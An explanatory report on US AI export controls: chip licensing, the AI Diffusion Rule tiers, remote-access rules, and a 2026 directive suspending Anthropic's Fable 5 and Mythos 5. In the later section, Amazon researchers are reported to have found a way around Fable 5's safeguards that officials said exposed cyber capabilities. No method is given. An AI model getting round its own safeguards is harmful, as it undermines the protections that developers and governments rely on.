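# AI export controls and the global hierarchy of technical capability

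## What do AI export controls restrict, and what is a hierarchy of capability?

AI export controls are legal limits on sending advanced computer chips, AI models or the technology behind them to foreign countries or foreign persons. The United States has the most extensive controls, which it justifies on national security grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Britain, a close US ally, the member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

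Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access came back around 1 July. The order restricted access by nationality, but Americans had lost the models too because Anthropic did not try to sort its users that way. A security order had determined what a British hospital could run, and the British government had no vote on it. Whether such controls create a lasting ranking of countries, or only act on one that markets had already produced, depends a good deal on what they restrict and by what legal means.

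### The four things a government can restrict

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training and running one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. A government that wants to limit who has such models can therefore restrict the chips and the machines that make them, the renting of chips, the finished model, or its use over the internet.

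Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical objects and very few companies make them. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts the American designer Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors at about 88 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and the Dutch firm ASML has an effective monopoly on the lithography machines needed to make them. The exporter has to obtain a licence before shipping and check who the buyer is. The usual way around these controls is diversion, in which a buyer in a third country takes delivery lawfully and passes the goods on. US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of doing this with Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Chipmaking machines are harder to divert because they are enormous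 and need their supplier's engineers to keep them running.

US law long allowed companies to rent chips that they could not buy. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese AI companies could therefore lawfully rent abroad the Nvidia chips that they could not buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they did this, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap in the rules.

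BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small cluster by frontier standards.

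For a government controlling exports, renting has an advantage over selling chips because the operator can end the service, while a sale can't be undone. Its weakness is that the operator has to find out who is behind each customer. BIS also adds up capacity only within one site or across "linked" sites, so a customer that spread its rentals over several unconnected data centres might stay below the threshold. That would make a large training run less efficient, since its chips need to work closely together.

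Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A licence requirement on weights binds only people who ask permission, so protection against theft depends on the developer's own security. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the worry that putting data centres in semi-friendly states would give host governments physical access that makes it easier to steal weights, and recalls that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Copied weights cannot be recovered, and a control cannot withhold weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, as with open-weight models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the control from May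 2025 and BIS removed it in November 2026.

Most users have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay with the developer. The developer can enforce a restriction within hours by closing accounts, but deciding which accounts to close is harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also arrive through other companies' software, automated agents and internal tools that foreign employees use. Capabilities typically leak from hosted models through distillation, in which someone asks a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates the original rather than copying it, but it may have much of the capability that made the original worth restricting.

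### The legal tools, step by step

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Part 734*, a company has no duties under the regulations if its item and activity both fall outside them. If the item falls inside, the exporter works out whether the transaction needs a licence from how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, what it is for and who will receive it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a subsidiary outside China, such as one in Singapore, if the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

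Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the policy BIS uses to judge applications, and BIS can change that policy without changing the requirement. In January 2026, it moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the conditions in BIS's rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred party uses the chips remotely.

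BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The June order to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The letters are meant to let BIS act quickly, but because they are confidential, other developers cannot read them to learn how the controls might apply to them.

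BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an American chip designer shows controlled technology to an engineer from India in its California office, that counts as an export to India.

It is doubtful that hosted access to a model counts as any kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the developer releases nothing when a user receives an answer, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The likely objection is that users can still extract the technology through distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The essay's argument is therefore stronger under the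 existing text. For users abroad, too, BIS had long taken the view that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. Of the four objects of control, hosted access is the one Washington can cut off fastest, but also the one it has the weakest legal basis for controlling.

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Once BIS adds an organisation, suppliers need a licence to send it the items its listing specifies. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities involved in developing and producing advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

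Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so a list of names would achieve little if it covered only goods leaving American ports. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to US regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. For example, if a Chinese company designs a processor and a Taiwanese factory relies on the specified American equipment to make it, the processor may be subject to US law even if it never enters the United States, and the factory may need Washington's permission to hand it over. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that BIS wrote a version of the rule aimed at Huawei and in 2022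 extended the method to Chinese organisations in advanced computing, which are marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. The version for advanced computing chips now applies whatever their destination.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this sort of reach "weaponized interdependence". As Ereli summarises them, globalisation concentrated cross-border business in a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut off particular users (the chokepoint effect). The foreign direct product rule is an almost pure example of the chokepoint effect. The customer screening and reports that BIS now demands from chip exporters are examples of the panopticon effect. They deserve more attention than they get, because a government that knows who is computing what, and where, can target its next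 restriction much better.

### Three powers and three gaps

A hierarchy of AI capability ranks countries by their power to build frontier AI, to use it, and to decide who else may do either. The last is close to what the British scholar Susan Strange called structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others must act. Ereli places the United States and China in the top tier as "architects", followed by aspiring builders such as India, Britain and the Gulf states, and then a large periphery. These tiers are useful, but a country can have some of the three powers without the rest. On 11 June 2026, Britain had full use of Fable 5 but no say over whether it would still have it on the 13th. The Netherlands has no leading frontier developer, yet every country that wants to make the most advanced chips needs a Dutch machine.

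Discussions of "the AI gap" also tend to conflate three gaps. The gap between the United States and China is mostly in building AI. Both can train advanced models, and together they hold roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites. American controls exist to preserve this gap.

The United States and its allies differ little in their everyday use of AI but very widely in their power to make decisions over it. According to the EU institutions' own figures, the bloc depends on non-EU countries for 70 per cent of its cloud computing. Europeans had known this for years without much minding, and came to resent it only after the June order.

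The gap between rich and poor countries begins with how many people use AI. About 5 per cent of the population uses it in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones, according to United Nations figures quoted by Ereli. Ereli attributes this mainly to unreliable electricity, poor connectivity, and a shortage of skilled workers and capital. If that is right, removing every export control would change little in most low-income countries, at least at first.

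### What would count as entrenchment

A control entrenches the hierarchy if it makes the ranking wider, longer-lasting or harder to leave than it would be without the control. Width is the gap between the leader and another country in compute or in the quality of the models it can run. Duration is reflected in the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability in a given country. How hard the ranking is to leave can be judged by whether countries ever move from using frontier AI to building it, and what they have to spend or give up to do so.

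The word "otherwise" makes the definition hard to apply, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without controls. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML did not get their market positions from BIS, so the concentration of AI does not show that controls caused it. Better evidence would compare countries of similar wealth and electricity supply that Washington has treated differently, or one country before and after a rule. Controls could also weaken the hierarchy. Winter-Levy notes that critics of broad controls believe American restrictions on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow. Similarly, a control that pushes a country into making its own chips might widen the gap for some years and then make it easier for that country to leave the hierarchy.

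It also matters whether one measures a country's absolute gains or its relative position. Suppose a country's compute doubles from 10 units to 20 while the leader's quadruples from 100 to 400. The country can do twice as much as before, but it has fallen from a tenth of the leader's level to a twentieth. The doubling matters more to a hospital reading scans, which can still benefit from a model that arrives a year late. Last year's model may be of little use to a bank defending its network against an attacker who has this year's. So the same control can leave a country better off in medicine and worse off in security.

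Export controls aimed at one rival also rank every other country. Chips can pass through third countries and data centres can rent computing power to foreigners, so a rule against China works only if it also covers the places China might use to get round it. US officials must then judge how far to trust each of those places. Winter-Levy describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the best technology within a small group of allies and exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Tight controls can also restrict allies within that group. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* criticises the June order because it "brands allies as adversaries".

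BIS (2026) presented the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building next door has to wait for one. Malaysia may well end up hosting more compute than before but having less say over it.

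## How have US chip controls sorted countries?

The first US controls on AI chips targeted China. On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licences for the most advanced chips and for certain machines used to make them. BIS later said it wanted to stop some foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. It expected them to use AI to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems that handle radar and jamming, and surveil their own citizens. Over the next four years, BIS extended the controls far beyond China, and each time it had to decide which other countries it trusted.

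### From one country to many

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a slower connection and so needed no licence.

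BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping the connection test. A chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did one scoring as little as 1,600 if its area was small enough for that performance. Without the area rule, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

The 2023 changes also extended the controls to many more countries. Exporters now needed licences to send advanced chips to most of the countries grouped in US regulations over concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain among them, and the groups also include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS extended its licence requirement for chipmaking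 machines from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The changes also introduced the licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies outside China.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended US jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor to supply data quickly. Without this memory, a fast AI chip is idle much of the time. Under these rules, buyers in Poland, India or Brazil could still usually order as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for.

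### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

That would have changed under the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped sales to others.

BIS justified such broad controls by arguing that chips or models sent abroad could be stolen or diverted, even from an ally with good export controls. It noted that Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS also held that the benefits of AI would not spread unless trustworthy foreign organisations could get chips in large quantities, and that American developers might need big clusters abroad to keep their lead. It therefore planned to let large clusters grow mainly in countries where the risk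 of diversion was low, and to let the most advanced American models leave the United States only under strict security.

The text of the rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, divided the world as follows.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, once they certified how they would use the chips | No licence for companies based there, on security conditions |
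| Middle | Everyone else, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A company's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Polish company building a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence for any large order.

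Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027 combined. Chips imported before 2025 did not count. A government could raise its cap by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances, although none had done so when BIS published the rule. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up its country's cap. That would have been enough for nearly every university. A buyer's subsidiaries shared its allowance, so a company could not increase it by setting up more subsidiaries.

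The cap was the same for every country it covered, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, was allowed as many units as Malta, which has about half a million.

### How tight was the cap?

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models when BIS was drafting the rule, and it scores 15,832 units. Dividing the cap by that score gives the number of H100s a country could import under it:

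790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations, so the natural test is how long those chips would take to train a model of that size. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice a training run gets only part of that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another, and 40 per cent is a reasonable estimate. Together the chips would manage:

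49,900 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.97 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days. A country that used its entire cap could have trained a model at the threshold in about two months, or one month if it had doubled its cap through assurances.

This limit was not particularly tight by the standards of January 2025, when few developers anywhere had trained a model of that size. But the calculation assumes that all 50,000 chips are in one place and used for one model, while a real country would divide them among banks, cloud companies, ministries and research institutes. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, twice as many as all of India was to be allowed to import over three years under its cap.

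The cap would also have become tighter each year. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year". If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would be sixteen times as big after two years, and the same 50,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to complete one. So the cap left a middle-tier country enough computing power to run AI widely and to build models that would have counted as advanced in early 2025, but not enough to keep up with the frontier.

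### What a country could do to get more

The national cap applied only to chips that BIS licensed in the ordinary way. Companies could become "validated end users" by having BIS approve their data centres in advance, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that their chips would not count against the cap.

Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let them build in nearly any country outside the bottom tier under one authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A middle-tier company could get only national status, which required a separate authorisation for each country, and its government had to have reached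 an arrangement with Washington. With that status, it could have held about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The 2027 limit would have allowed one approved company more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined.

Operators had to meet demanding conditions, including the security standard that US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Their server rooms could not have windows and needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet their staff for past work with the Chinese state and end their dependence on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment. National applicants had to give BIS lists of their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby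 servers. Much of this is sensible protection against theft, though the customer lists would also have added to the panopticon effect.

The rule was much stricter about training advanced models than about running them, even for companies that met every condition. According to AGORA's text, a validated end user needed further permission to use chips in a middle-tier country to train a model covered by the weights control, or to rent chips to a middle-tier company for that purpose. Without that permission, it could still fine-tune such a model using up to 25 per cent of the original training operations, and run models for customers without any special limit. A single company could therefore have had 320,000 H100s in a middle-tier country and still have needed American consent to build a frontier model on them.

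### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers could still publish weights for anyone to download. The threshold was designed to rise as published models improved. BIS would not control a closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the control on a closed model would lapse once an open one caught up. In principle, the most a middle-tier country could lose was the difference between the best closed model and the best open one.

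The weights control also covered foreign developers. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold on American chips in France and kept the weights private, those weights would have been subject to US export rules. BIS would by default have refused a licence to send them to a company based in India. France was in the top tier for buying chips, but it would not have had the final say over who could receive a French model.

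### Objections and withdrawal

The BIS rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier. On the day it was issued, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the restrictions on some member states, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Their objection also had a practical basis, because the EU is a single market in which companies are used to buying equipment in one member state and using it in another. It is hard to see why Polish buyers needed a cap when German buyers did not, since Poland is also in NATO and has the same EU export regulations. The rule listed the top-tier countries but gave no criteria for joining them, so Poland could not tell what it would have to change to qualify.

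The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. By then, Morrison Foerster notes, industry and US allies had protested. One reason the Commerce Department gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months.

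The long interval caused confusion about which requirements still applied. Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used it to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026). BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that these companies had needed a licence all along. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement for companies with Chinese parents dated from November 2023 and that the pause in enforcing the Diffusion Rule had never lifted it.

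### Case-by-case decisions, and a deal for China

Without the tiers, the US government went back to deciding on individual sales and companies. It also began promoting packages of American AI technology abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025 (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*).

China was the most surprising beneficiary. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Chinese buyers chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above chips it had already decided to allow. Blackwell chips score far higher and still don't qualify.

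Besides the limit on volume and the screening of remote users, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States and third-party testing there, according to Baker McKenzie. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that the exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Most of these conditions put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones and do less to limit how a Chinese laboratory can use the chips it receives.

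The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS had planned to ration chips of that speed in Poland and Switzerland, and a year later a company in Shanghai could apply to buy them. The H200 was a generation old by then, and BIS could still refuse any application. Even so, the two policies are hard to explain by one consistent view of which countries are dangerous.

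### The November 2026 rule

BIS tightened its policy again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS reviews the data centres' licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold of 12 million units have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The restriction still applies after the chips are first sold, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer also needs a licence. The threshold is low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let any single buyer in the middle tier import more than twice as much every year without a licence.

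The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but created a new ranking. It restored the older licence requirements for countries such as Saudi Arabia, alongside the new ones for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Buyers in Poland and India, which had shared the middle tier with Brazil and Malaysia, can now generally get advanced chips without a licence. They need one if a Chinese company owns them or if the chips are for a data centre that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of computing power.

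The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, which might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Chip designers based in countries that need licences have fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their advanced processors are not restricted. This may matter more in the long run than the restrictions on buying chips, because designing its own is one of the few ways a country could reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

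BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. This suggests that the White House now considers the ranking of countries too important to leave to the agency that specialises in it.

### What Congress has done

Many members of Congress want firmer limits on China than the administration has set. In 2025 they tried to pass the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The regulatory conditions on H200 sales later had a similar effect. Introl's *BIS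 Export Policy Shift* reports that the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy.

Three more bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, are close to becoming law. The House included all three in its final version of the defence bill, and on 9 December 2026 The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. Support grew after senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hostile questions about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China.

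The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. These chips are one generation ahead of the H200s that BIS may still approve (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act, as first introduced, would require a way to verify a chip's location. US lawmakers also want to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling advanced equipment to China. If the bills pass, a president could no longer offer China Blackwell chips in a trade deal during the ban, but could still bargain with nearly every other country.

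### Are deals more hierarchical than tiers?

In access to chips alone, the present system is less hierarchical than the Diffusion Rule would have been. Most countries in the old middle tier have no cap, and many need no licence. Even those that need one may get many chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Each allowance exceeds the computing power of the Diffusion Rule's national cap of 50,000 H100s. But the rule would have let an approved national company hold roughly as much at about that time, so the Gulf companies might have done nearly as well under it.

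The difference is greater for countries with less to offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Kenya could look up how many chips it might import, what security it would need and what its government had to negotiate. A government bargaining for its own deal has no such published terms, and its chances depend on its money, energy supply and relations with the current US president. The United Arab Emirates can bargain on that basis much more easily than Kenya.

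The tiers were less dependable than they looked, however. BIS had set no caps beyond 2027, and the scheme ended within four months. Both tiers and deals left the ranking entirely to Washington, but published tiers at least applied the same limits to countries in the same position and let them object together, as the Europeans did. Deals have given many countries more chips while making each more dependent on American discretion. Ranking by deal therefore probably spreads the power to use AI more evenly than the tiers did, but gives Washington more control over who may use it.

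## What happened when governments began restricting the models themselves?

Chip controls change a country's capabilities slowly because the country keeps the chips it already has, but access to a hosted model can end within hours. Before June 2026, American developers decided who could use their models, because the US government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. That month, the government asked for early access to the most capable new models, forced two of them offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

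### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump took the first of these steps on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It deals with models that are very good at cybersecurity, meaning they can find software flaws that defenders would want to repair and attackers would want to exploit. Officials had 60 days to design classified tests of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

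Under a voluntary framework, developers would give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer would select together. Everyone else would come after those partners.

This sequence is sensible because it can give American organisations time to use a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get it. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. It doesn't mention allied governments, although hospitals and banks in allied countries run much of the same software.

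Trump's order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Lobbying had reportedly cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models. The EU's powers are in a published law, but the American threshold is classified, so a foreign government can't tell which models its companies are likely to receive late.

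### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that Washington had approved the release.

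Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its business partners, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon alerted the administration. On Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick said the problem needed fixing quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon.

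Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times (2026) published Bloomberg's account. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models, re-exporting them or transferring them within a country. The requirement also covered deemed exports, including those to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

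*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card may show where customers live, but not their citizenship. Axios reports that when Amodei called back to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, cutting off American users was intentional rather than the result of a badly drafted order.

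Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that the letter relied on. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

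The second power applies to particular countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. The firm also points out that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed, and who would decide. Meanwhile, an American customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive.

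### What each side said about the risk

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls. The administration says it warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and that Anthropic then brushed off its concerns. Officials also believed the weakness gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

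Anthropic said publicly that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that if the government withdrew models for such findings, no developer could release a new one. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If the results are right, the directive denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

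Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The administration has published no evidence for its more alarming account. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carried out such assessments.

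CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate, so the government's specialists evidently thought the weakness needed repair. They may also have seen evidence that they could not publish. But the public evidence better supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous this weakness was.

### Who got access back first

Selected Americans regained access first. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a source as saying that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access, including many of the largest American companies. The administration did not say how it had chosen them.

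The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so access now depended more on having an approved American employer than on American citizenship. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but the French government could not.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. But it was still discussing with the government when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. Before the ban, the company had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

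Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments from Anthropic. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement:

- Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards.
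- Anthropic would quickly tell the government about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

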